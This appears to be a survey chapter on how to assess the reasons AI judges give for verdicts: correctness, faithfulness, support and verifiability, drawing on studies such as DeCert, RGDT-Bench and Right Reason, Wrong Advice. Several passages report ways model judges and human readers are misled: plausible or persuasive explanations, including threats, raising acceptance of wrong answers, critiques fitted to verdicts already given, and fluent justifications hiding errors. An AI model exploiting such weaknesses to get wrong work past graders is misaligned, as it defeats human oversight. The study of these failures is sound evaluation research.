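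Model graders can be too strict or too lenient. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a GPT-6 Astra judge decided whether rationales were properly grounded. It disagreed with the majority of human raters in 42 cases, and in 33 of those it rejected a rationale that the majority had accepted. A grader this strict would make spurious correctness look more common than it is. But the majority also accepted 238 of the 247 rationales the judge accepted, and the judge cost an estimated 2 cents or so per rationale instead of 60. Such a grader could be useful for a first pass if people then reviewed its rejections.

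*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) found the opposite problem when three model judges rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. The judges saw the case and one explanation, with no reference explanation for comparison. They rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for whether the stated reasons were true. These ratings barely distinguished explanations that would help the person get the request approved from those that wouldn't. A helpful explanation had a 56% to 62% chance of getting a higher rating than an unhelpful one, compared with 50% for guessing.

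Some of the unhelpful explanations may have been true but incomplete, so a high rating for truth would have been fair. But the ratings were no better at tracking whether the explanation was faithful. The judges did much better when asked the more specific question of whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. For GPT-6 Luna, the corresponding figure rose from 62% to 97%, although for Qwen3.8-27B it reached only 67%. This supports asking narrow questions, as MetaJudge and *R-Align* do, over asking a grader whether a rationale is good.

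### A match is not a cause

A judge's reasons can match the experts' without having influenced its verdict. In the Berlin Wall example, the judge that chose by position would get full marks for correctness, and the one that truthfully gave length as its reason would score 0.

In the slogan case, we can conclude that o3-mini chose B for the wrong reasons only if we assume that its stated reasons were the real ones. Emojis may have swayed it, as it reported, or it may have detected that A lacked the product's name and left this out of its reasons. Wang and colleagues found only that the verdict was right and the written reasons were poor. Likewise, o3's good reasons don't prove that it checked the character count before choosing.

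Like the shoppers in the stockings experiment, experts comparing two chatbot responses may give written reasons that leave out what swayed them. This matters less for correctness than for faithfulness, because a missing product name is a good reason to mark a response down whether or not it was what first put the expert off.

### Planting a known difference

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by changing one thing in a text, so that they know in advance what a good judge should notice. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, did this with scientific claims that a judge had to compare with the evidence. Some edits overstated a claim by widening its scope or making it more certain. For instance, a claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin could be extended to all basins, or lose the word "may". Other edits changed only the formatting,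 formality or clause order.

A good judge should change its verdict after the first kind of edit and keep it after the second. Chen and colleagues measure both:

$$S=\Pr[\text{same verdict after a harmless edit}]$$

$$R=\Pr[\text{different verdict after a meaning-changing edit}]$$

Neither is enough alone. A judge that gives every claim the same verdict has a perfect $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0.

Three people labelled 478 pairs of original and edited sentences without knowing which was which. The researchers used people because a language model might share the judges' blind spots. They kept the 246 meaning-changing pairs and 96 harmless pairs for which the majority label matched the intended edit. Seven judges, mostly small or inexpensive models, then graded the claims. The researchers turned each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off chosen so that the judge kept its verdict on at least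 90% of harmless edits.

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of meaning-changing ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive judge, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the meaning-changing edits. The judges responded to 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" becoming "all", and 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". Some of these misses may be due to a coarse grading scale, since a judge can detect a change without moving its grade past the cut-off.

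The human annotators had to quote the words that went beyond the evidence, but the researchers scored only the judges' verdicts, not their reasons. The results show that these judges overlook many important changes, but they are not direct evidence of how good the judges' reasons are.

The design would suit a test of reasons, though. Researchers could ask the judge to quote the offending words, as the annotators did, and compare the quotation with the edit. They would be unlikely to overlook another valid reason, because the edit is the only difference between the two versions. If removing "may" changed the verdict and the judge cited something else, its rationale would be incorrect and unfaithful.

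Such a test would also need a baseline in which the judge grades the same text again without any edit, because a rationale is not at fault for failing to name an edit if the verdict would have changed anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same sentence exactly the same grade only 41% of the time, even at its least random setting. Most of that variation did not cross the cut-off, as its verdict changed after only 8.3% of harmless edits.

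## Support: are the reasons enough for the verdict?

Suppose an insurer rejects a claim, and a model explains that the claimant missed the deadline. This is true, but the insurer had waived the deadline, so missing it doesn't justify the rejection. The rejection is still correct because the policy doesn't cover the loss. The verdict is correct and the stated reason is true, but the reason doesn't support the verdict.

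Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a similar case to introduce *RGDT-Bench*, a study of decisions under written rules. They gave six language models the rules and facts of cases about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. Another model extracted the claims from each answer's reasoning, and a program checked them against a list of what a full justification had to contain: the rules that apply, whether each condition holds, the evidence for it, and how the conditions combine. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had an incomplete justification.

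The true share is probably lower, because when people reviewed 360 of the results, they found that the procedure had recognised only 78.5% of the complete justifications. Zhao, Xu and colleagues also had 17 existing judges and reward models score the reasoning without seeing the list. The best one rated a complete justification above an incomplete one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

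Completeness is a stricter standard than support, though. "The policy doesn't cover the loss" is enough to reject the claim, but a model that gave only this reason could fail the completeness check because it left out the waiver. A test of support should instead check whether the verdict would hold whatever the unmentioned facts were.

### Scoring a rationale as an argument

*Judging the Justification* presents DeCert (Decision-Certificate Supervision), a method built on this idea. It treats a rationale as an argument for preferring one of two responses and, unlike the methods in the previous section, needs no reference rationale. DeCert was designed to select training examples for judges, but its three scores, each from 0 to 1, can also be used to assess a finished rationale.

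The first is soundness, which measures whether the claims are valid. A program splits the rationale into single claims and records which claims rest on which others. For each claim $j$, a model estimates how well the evidence supports it ($g_j$) and how well it follows from the claims beneath it ($\ell_j$). The claim's score is the lowest value of $g\ell$ among the claim itself and everything it rests on:

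$$q_j=\min_{h\,\in\,\{j\}\,\cup\,\text{claims under }j} g_h\,\ell_h$$

Suppose a judge writes that response B gives the wrong year, that B's total is therefore wrong, and that A is therefore more accurate. If the first claim scores 0.1 because B actually has the right year, the other two can score no more than 0.1, however well they follow from it. Each criterion, such as correctness or clarity, gets the score of its lowest-scoring claim, and the soundness score is a weighted product of the criterion scores. A criterion that the rationale doesn't mention gets a 1, so leaving it out doesn't lower the soundness score.

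Coverage is meant to catch that silence. A second model reads the request and both responses, but not the rationale, and lists up to six issues that ought to matter, each with an importance $\rho_t$ from 1 to 3. A further check matches each issue to at most one claim in the rationale, with a match score $m_t$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. If $q_t$ is the soundness of the matching claim, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_t \rho_t\,m_t\,q_t}{\sum_t \rho_t}$$

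For the Berlin Wall question, the list might contain B's wrong dates (importance 3) and its needless length (importance 1). A rationale that fully explains the wrong dates, with a soundness of 0.9, but ignores the length would score 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 out of 4, or about 0.68.

### The worst case for the verdict

The third score, decision support, measures whether the verified conclusions are enough to establish the verdict. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $\omega_k$, and the weights add up to 1. The comparison on that criterion has a value between −1 (B is clearly better) and 1 (A is clearly better), with 0 for a tie. The rationale's verified conclusions narrow this range to an interval with midpoint $M_k$ and half-width $H_k$. If the rationale establishes nothing about a criterion, the interval stays at −1 to 1, so $M_k$ is 0 and $H_k$ is 1.

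Let $v$ be 1 if the judge chose A and −1 if it chose B. The smallest advantage for the chosen response that is compatible with the rationale is

$$B=\sum_k \omega_k\,(v\,M_k-H_k)$$

Each criterion is counted at the midpoint of its interval, minus an allowance for whatever remains unsettled. The verdict is established if $B$ is above zero, which is the same as decision support, $(1+B)/2$, being above 0.5.

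Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4, and the judge chooses A. Its rationale establishes that A's advantage in accuracy lies between 0.5 and 1 and leaves clarity out. Then

$$B=0.6\times(0.75-0.25)+0.4\times(0-1)=0.30-0.40=-0.10$$

In the worst case, A is ahead by only 0.5 on accuracy, which contributes 0.30, and B is as far ahead as possible on clarity, which subtracts 0.40. So B could be the better response overall even if everything in the rationale is true.

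The table shows how other findings would change the result.

| What the rationale establishes | Worst case | Decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy between 0.5 and 1, nothing about clarity | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy between 0.5 and 1, a tie on clarity | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy of exactly 1, nothing about clarity | 0.20 | 0.60 |

One sentence showing that the responses are equally clear is enough to establish the verdict. The formula therefore distinguishes a tie from a gap in the argument, whereas a simple average would treat them the same. Showing that B contains an error, however, isn't enough to show that A is more accurate, since A may contain a worse one.

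The formula can be too demanding when one fault should decide the verdict. For code and science questions, DeCert gives correctness a weight of 0.40 and divides the rest among instruction-following, completeness and clarity. A rationale that proves only that A is right and B is wrong has a worst-case score of 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. Yet few people would want a comparison of clarity before rejecting a wrong answer to a physics problem. DeCert's prompt allows the judge to omit a criterion on which the responses don't differ, but the formula then counts the omission against the verdict.

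### How well the scores work

The researchers tested the scores by planting flaws in 2,000 judgments and counting a flaw as caught if the score fell by more than 0.05. The combined score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes the combined score zero.

| Planted flaw | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
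| Missing reasons for the verdict | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Reversed verdict | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

Each score is best at catching a different flaw, which is a good reason to keep them separate. The combined score also raised some false alarms. It fell in 16.5% of the cases where the researchers added a genuine merit of the losing response, and in 20.5% of the cases where they added true but irrelevant details.

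Missing reasons are the flaw that matters most for support, but the decision support score caught fewer than half of them. The formula implies that it should have caught nearly all. When a verified conclusion in favour of the verdict is removed, its criterion returns to the full interval, and with DeCert's published weights the score must then fall by more than 0.05. Perhaps many of the missing conclusions had never passed verification, or perhaps the working version lowers the score less for missing conclusions than the formula does.

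One of the published examples also suggests that the score is looser in practice. In it, two responses calculate how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly answers 6.62 hours. Response B converts the speed of light wrongly and answers about five minutes. Two rationales support choosing A. One identifies the conversion error, while the other states that B's "about 5 minutes" is factually correct and justifies the choice mostly by A's presentation.

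| Rationale | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the error | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accepts the wrong answer | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

The second rationale gets full marks for decision support because, as *Judging the Justification* explains, the conclusions stated in both rationales favour A. It could hardly get them if only verified conclusions counted. Decision support here shows only that the stated reasons point towards the verdict. A reader needs the soundness score to know whether those reasons are true.

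All three scores also depend on language models to check claims, list the issues and match the claims to the issues. The list of issues is the weakest part. On 500 cases with human annotations, GPT-4o-mini, the model DeCert uses, found only 29% of the issues people had listed, and 32% of the issues it listed matched theirs. The larger GPT-4o found 30%. Some of the unmatched issues may be valid points that the annotators missed, as happened with the expert lists in the previous section. Even so, a rationale can get a perfect coverage score and omit most of what people thought important. DeCert doesn't need reference rationales, but it uses its list of issues as a kind of reference, and that list is less reliable than a human expert's.

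### When one true reason is not enough

DeCert's weights estimate how a good judge would decide. When a decision follows from written rules, however, a program can calculate exactly which facts it depends on. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* uses this to test explanations of denied requests. The rules deny each request and a language model only explains the denial, so the study provides no evidence about whether models report their own reasons faithfully.

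In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone makes the family ineligible. Gemma 4 12B gave the excess assets as the reason and cited the right regulation. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will still be ineligible because of the home.

In one sense this explanation fully supports the verdict, because assets above the limit are enough for a denial whatever else is true of the family. But it doesn't tell the family what the outcome depends on. It lacks what *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* calls recourse validity. An explanation has recourse validity if changing some of the facts it cites, without changing what the person is asking for, could reverse the decision.

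Let $R_1,\dots,R_n$ be the separate reasons for a denial, each a set of changeable facts that is enough to cause it, and let $C$ be the changeable facts that the explanation cites. The explanation has recourse validity if and only if

$$C\cap R_i\neq\varnothing \quad\text{for every } i$$

The explanation must cite at least one fact from every reason for the denial, because any reason it leaves out is enough to uphold the denial. There are two reasons to deny the family, its assets and its home, and the explanation cites only its assets.

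One reason is enough when all the reasons share a fact. Suppose a library refuses a loan because visitors can't borrow rare books and can't borrow more than three books at once. Both reasons depend on the borrower being a visitor, so becoming a member removes both obstacles. One of the seven rule systems in the study, based on GitHub's access permissions, works like this. In the other six, which cover computer access and US benefits, no single reason was enough in 95% to 100% of the denials with several reasons. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't describe real applicants.

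The researcher scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models. On denials with several reasons, 92% to 99% of the explanations by the strongest commercial models had recourse validity, compared with 23% to 70% for open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters. On denials with four or more reasons, the average fell to 84% for the commercial models and 12% for the open ones.

When a denial had several reasons, checking whether an explanation named a true one did not show whether the explanation was helpful, meaning that the person could succeed by changing what it cited. The check did work for smaller open models when a denial had only one reason. There, a helpful explanation had a 93% chance of scoring higher than an unhelpful one. With several reasons, the chance across all 20 models was 49%, no better than guessing. Of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37% were unhelpful.

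Even recourse validity is a lenient standard, because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would reverse the decision. When a program applied the exact changes that three models' explanations recommended, the decision reversed in only 17% to 21% of cases, although 25% to 34% of the same explanations had recourse validity. The measurements depend on a model to extract the cited facts, but its extractions led to the same conclusion as a human reader's in 95% of 200 explanations.

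A verdict can have several reasons that are each enough to support it, which also complicates the earlier test of adding a missing dose to a medical answer and asking the judge again. If the answer also recommends the wrong drug, the judge may still fail it, even though the missing dose was a true reason and enough for the verdict. To find out whether the judge relied on the missing dose, the researcher would have to correct the drug first.

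### Asking the judge a better question

The three model judges in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* passed most explanations when asked whether the reasons were true, but did better when asked whether changing exactly the cited facts would reverse the denial. In the housing case, for example, the family's assets really are too high, so a judge asked only whether the reasons are true has no reason to reject the explanation.

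On the second question, the average ratings by GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B ranked the 20 models in almost the same order as the exact calculation. The third judge, Qwen3.8-27B, improved much less, so a better question doesn't make up for a weak judge.

A third question, about the overall quality of the explanation, worked nearly as well as the more specific question about the outcome, but partly because it came straight after it in the prompt. With both questions in the same prompt, GPT-6 Luna rated a helpful explanation above an unhelpful one 95% of the time on quality and 97% on the outcome. When the researcher asked Luna each question separately, on 700 explanations, the outcome question still reached 97%, while quality fell from 94% to 89%.

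The wording of the prompt also matters for the models that write the explanations. Asking three of them to tell the person exactly what needed to change made almost no difference to recourse validity, but asking for every rule that caused the denial raised it by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had scored below 90%.

### Do the parts add up to the verdict?

Most AI judges have no exact decision rule to compare with their reasons, but some score each criterion before giving an overall verdict, so researchers can check whether the verdict follows from those scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. In a single answer, each of four judges compared a pair of responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion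 should count, and gave an overall verdict.

If $o_i$ is the overall score for comparison $i$ and $f_{ij}$ its score on criterion $j$, the simplest model of the verdict is

$$o_i=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij}+\varepsilon_i$$

The researchers estimated the weights $\beta_j$ that best predict each judge's verdicts. They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. The table shows how much of the variation in the verdicts the better version left unexplained.

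| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their rubrics, but these figures probably overstate the problem. The prompt told judges to weigh the criteria according to the subject. A judge might give correctness most of the weight for a maths problem and style most of the weight for a poem, and both verdicts would follow from its scores. A single set of weights for all questions would still leave some of the variation in verdicts unexplained. The researchers also recorded a tie whenever they couldn't extract a verdict, which adds noise. The highest figures, where the criterion scores barely predict the verdict, are harder to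 explain in these ways. All these judges are old, and the study used only one benchmark.

The study also found a rank correlation above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. The five criteria may therefore reflect one general impression rather than five separate reasons for a verdict, or the better models on this benchmark may really be better at nearly everything. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that the reliability statistics researchers borrow from test theory also depend partly on the samples that the judge scores. To learn about the judge itself, researchers need cases with known answers or differently worded instructions.

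A judge's rationale can also support its verdict without being the real reason for it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to check whether judges' written critiques supported their verdicts on medical and scientific answers. In seven of eight settings, the critique supported the verdict more often when the judge gave the verdict before the critique. This would happen if judges fit their critiques to verdicts they have already given, so agreement between the two is no evidence of faithfulness. The verdict-first format was also the most accurate in five of the eight settings, perhaps because writing a poor critique first can mislead a weak judge.

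### One rule or fifty-seven

A judge's reasons can also fully support its verdict and still depend on how many rules it had to consider. In an example from *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), a user asks whether it is safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. An AI system replies that it is generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without encouraging the user to contact a medical professional. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked this reply against only a rule on regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when it checked the reply against a longer set that included the same rule.

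The researchers, from Princeton University, tested six judges on 500 scenarios. They used 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. Each judge ruled on every rule in a separate call and then on the whole set in one call. With "yes, violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, the verdict on the whole set $C$ should be

$$Y_C=\max_{c_i\in C}Y_{c_i}$$

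because breaking any rule breaks the set.

The violation rate differed significantly between the two methods for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge. In almost all of these cases, the judge was more lenient when it saw the whole set. Some of the largest differences were on style rules, such as being concise. Others were on rules that OpenAI ranks among the most important, including staying within an agreed scope of autonomy and trying to prevent imminent harm.

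In these tests, the judge had to rule on each of the 57 rules before giving its overall verdict, and the verdict almost always followed from those rulings. The written reasons therefore supported the verdict, and someone reading the judge's answer on the whole set would not notice the discrepancy. It appeared only when the researchers asked about the rules separately.

The overall verdict contradicted the separate rulings in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of this increase arises because more checks create more chances for error. If a judge wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time, and its errors were independent, 57 separate checks would produce at least one false violation in 44% of scenarios. The shift towards leniency on individual rules is better evidence that the surrounding rules change how a judge reads each one.

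Liao and colleagues have no correct answers to show which reading is right. A judge that sees only the rule "be creative" may condemn a plain answer to a plain question, even though other rules would show that a plain answer was acceptable. Courts likewise read the provisions of a law together. But two other studies support separate checks. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges were more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time, although this requires a separate call for each. Zhang and colleagues found the same in seven of eight settings, using the majority verdict of three stronger models as the standard. A small judge that assessed all the criteria at once also became more likely to say that a response met them. However, the criteria in these studies are mostly independent, so the results may not apply to rules that limit one another.

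Asking judges to go through the rules one by one didn't reliably help. Compared with a plain prompt, it made three of the six judges more consistent and two less consistent. Training Gemma 4 31B to match its own separate rulings reduced the share of inconsistent verdicts from 71% to 38%.

Rewriting the rules also helped. Liao and colleagues used an automated process to produce two revised sets, both with added rules about which instructions take priority and when exceptions apply. With the same judge, the revisions made 18% and 21% of scenarios consistent, while 4% became inconsistent. The added rules also make the judge's reasons easier to check, because if a judge excuses a violation on the grounds that another rule takes priority, a reader can look up whether it does.

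## Verifiability: does reading the reasons help someone spot a wrong answer?

A written justification is verifiable to the extent that it lets a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, and persuasive to the extent that it makes the reader accept the answer, right or wrong. Suppose people who see only an AI system's answers accept 60% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. If explanations raise these figures to 80% and 70%, people have become more trusting but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the figures instead become 80% and 30%, the explanations have helped people tell them apart.

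Verifiability depends on the reader as well as the text. A reason such as "the third line drops a minus sign" helps only a reader who can follow the algebra.

Most experiments on this question concern AI answers in general, such as solutions to exam problems. Only a few have people review an AI judge's verdicts, and this section discusses those last. The general results are still relevant because a verdict is an answer to a question, such as "Is this sentence accurate?" But someone checking a verdict usually has the judged text at hand, which may make the reasons easier to check.

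### More acceptance, no more insight

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether explanations persuade AI judges and whether they help the judges spot wrong answers. Fourteen models looked at images, such as medical scans or charts, and decided whether answers to questions about them were right. They judged 84 right and 96 wrong answers, first without explanations and then with explanations by GPT-5.4 mini that supported the answers.

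With a plain explanation, the judges accepted 87.4% of the right answers, up from 76.7%, and 70.3% of the wrong ones, up from 57.6%. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, splits such a change into two parts. Let $a$ be the share of right answers that a reader accepts and $b$ the share of wrong ones. Then

$$d'=z(a)-z(b),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(a)+z(b)\,]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% about 1. The first quantity, $d'$, measures how well the reader tells right from wrong. The second, $c$, measures how reluctant the reader is to accept anything. With the average rates above, $d'$ goes from 0.54 to 0.61, while $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84.

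Cai and colleagues calculated both quantities for each judge and averaged them, and the result was much the same. The judges clearly became more likely to accept answers, but the small rise in $d'$ could be due to chance. Their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed most of the change.

Extra text alone doesn't explain the effect. Generic text with no details about the case made the judges slightly more reluctant to accept an answer, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much more reluctant. Of the answers that judges called "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the generic text was added. The researchers also tried 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, which on average worked about as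 well as a plain explanation.

Not every judge followed the pattern. With plain explanations, GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more of the wrong answers (39% instead of 28%) and fewer of the right ones (17% instead of 23%), which is what a verifiable explanation should achieve. But on a separate set of questions, explanations did make Luna more accepting, so it is not a consistent exception.

### The balanced measure

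Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a single score for verifiability. A reader first judges whether an answer is right without seeing the justification, and a reader then judges it with the justification. The second reader may be the same person or model as the first, or a different one. The answers fall into four cells, according to whether they are right and whether the first judgment was correct. In each cell, $v$ is the share of judgments that are correct once the reader has the justification. The score is the plain average:

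$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac{1}{4}\,(v_{\text{TP}}+v_{\text{FN}}+v_{\text{TN}}+v_{\text{FP}})$$

True positives (TP) are right answers the first reader accepted, and false negatives (FN) are right answers the first reader rejected. True negatives (TN) are wrong answers the first reader rejected, and false positives (FP) are wrong answers the first reader accepted.

An invented example shows why the cells have equal weight. A model gives 100 answers, and 90 are right. The table shows how many answers readers judge correctly with two styles of justification.

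| Cell | Answers | Judged correctly, smooth style | Judged correctly, open style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted at first (TP) | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Right, rejected at first (FN) | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong, rejected at first (TN) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong, accepted at first (FP) | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| $v_{\text{bal}}$ | | 0.56 | 0.81 |

Both styles lead to 91 correct judgments, but readers catch only one of the ten wrong answers with the smooth style and seven with the open style. Ordinary accuracy doesn't show this difference because most of the answers are right. A reader who accepts everything would get 90% accuracy in this example but a $v_{\text{bal}}$ of only 0.5.

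Splitting the answers by the first judgment also shows which errors the reader caught from the answer alone. A justification deserves little credit for those. It should get credit for exposing errors the reader would otherwise have missed, without leading the reader to change judgments that were already correct.

The score has two weaknesses. It gives small and large cells equal weight, so a single judgment in the cell of four answers changes the total by 0.06. It also partly measures the reader's skill. A reader who ignores the justification but judges every answer correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, will make a correct second judgment about 80% of the time in every cell and score about 0.8. Comparing two kinds of justification with the same readers is therefore more informative than the score by itself.

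### Students, stronger models and smoother errors

Zhu and colleagues tested people on 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a placement test each judged eight answers without the justification and eight others with it. They made 127 correct judgments out of 152 (83.6%) without the justification and 123 out of 152 (80.9%) with it. The difference is too small to show that justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

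These students could judge most of the answers for themselves. By contrast, three small commercial models that had to respond immediately scored 55.0% without the justification and 84.8% with it. When the same models could reason first, they scored 85.0% without the justification, so reading it helped them about as much as reasoning did.

The three models replaced human readers in the rest of the study. Zhu and colleagues let the models reason first when they saw only the answer, and had them respond immediately when they saw the justification, because these settings agreed best with the students. Agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa was about 0.5 in each case), so the findings below describe model readers and only suggest how people might respond.

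Across seven models and five sets of questions, the models with the most accurate answers tended to give the least verifiable justifications. The gap came mainly from their wrong answers. Strong models may write smoother arguments for their mistakes, but they also make different mistakes. If a model fails only on the hardest questions, its errors would be hard to spot however it explained them. The first judgment adjusts for this only roughly. The counts may also be small. Each set had 200 questions, so a model that answers 95% correctly gives only ten wrong answers, which are split between two of the four cells.

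Preference training, which teaches a model to produce responses people prefer, had a similar effect. In Tulu 3.1 8B, an open model, it lowered the FP score on school arithmetic from 0.717 to 0.602. This means that when readers had at first accepted a wrong answer, they recognized it as wrong after reading the justification 60% of the time, down from 72%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made wrong answers more fluent and removed cues that readers could have used. But the model got different questions wrong before and after training, so harder remaining errors could account for some of the drop.

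Changing only the style of a justification didn't reliably help. The researchers rewrote justifications as numbered steps, in formal language, or in simpler language. On school arithmetic, each version lowered the score for all three models tested. Making the models sound unsure about their least confident answers barely helped, because their confidence was often a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

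Two methods did help, and both added information that the original justification lacked:

- **Reflect-and-rephrase** compares a solution with several other attempts at the same problem, then rewrites the justification to point out where they disagree. It raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 on mathematics but had no consistent effect on factual questions.
- **Oracle-rephrase** splits a justification into separate claims, has a stronger model check each one and marks the doubtful ones in the text. It raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual questions.

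In the second method, the reader is partly reading the stronger model's opinion, so the gain depends on having a better checker. That checker might be more useful as the judge.

### When readers can't solve the problem

Readers who could work out the answer themselves may not need an explanation, so *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems that were probably too hard for its participants. The participants had finished high school, and the problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

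Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only R1's answer. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against the answer. A separate model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered. The table gives the results, with $d'$ calculated from the first two columns.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | $d'$ |
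|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that arguments for and against an answer are the only kind of explanation that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that full reasoning persuades people without informing them. Their figures don't support this. People who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate as those who saw the two-sided arguments. They accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Summaries also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, although Palod and colleagues say only the two-sided arguments did both.

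The two-sided arguments have an advantage if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because people accepted 46.9% of wrong answers with them and 54.0% with the full reasoning. But all these differences are uncertain. Each group made about 200 judgments, so a gap of 6 or 7 points in accuracy can easily arise by chance.

Palod and colleagues also measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer, 43.9% for those who saw the one-sided argument, and 40.9% for those who saw both sides. The one-sided argument made people accept somewhat more wrong answers than the answer alone did, but the share was lower because they also accepted more right ones.

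People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83.0% of cases and the full reasoning in only 56.5%. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted far fewer answers and judged 66.7% correctly. Confused reasoning may be a useful warning that a polished summary would remove.

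### Swaying people who already know

In an experiment on common sense, arguments for and against an answer gave no such help. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct choice was "bedroom". People rated the plausibility of individual answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading arguments by GPT-4o. An earlier study had collected ratings of the same answers without arguments.

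The table shows the average ratings. The gap between right and wrong answers indicates how well people distinguished them.

| Arguments shown | Social: right | Social: wrong | Gap | General: right | General: wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
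| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers. Arguments in favour of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers but lowered those of right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending an obvious answer as merely "plausible" makes people doubt what they had taken for granted. Arguments against an answer lowered both ratings, but lowered those of right answers more.

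The right answer to a common-sense question is largely the one most people find plausible, so participants could learn little from the arguments. The arguments mostly described possible circumstances, such as the bedroom being shared, that weren't in the question and that readers couldn't check.

### Law-school questions

Explanations helped much more in a study of logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people, in four groups of 20, ten questions each along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six right and four wrong. Recovery means rejecting a wrong AI answer and choosing the right option instead.

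| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right AI answers | Recovered from wrong ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

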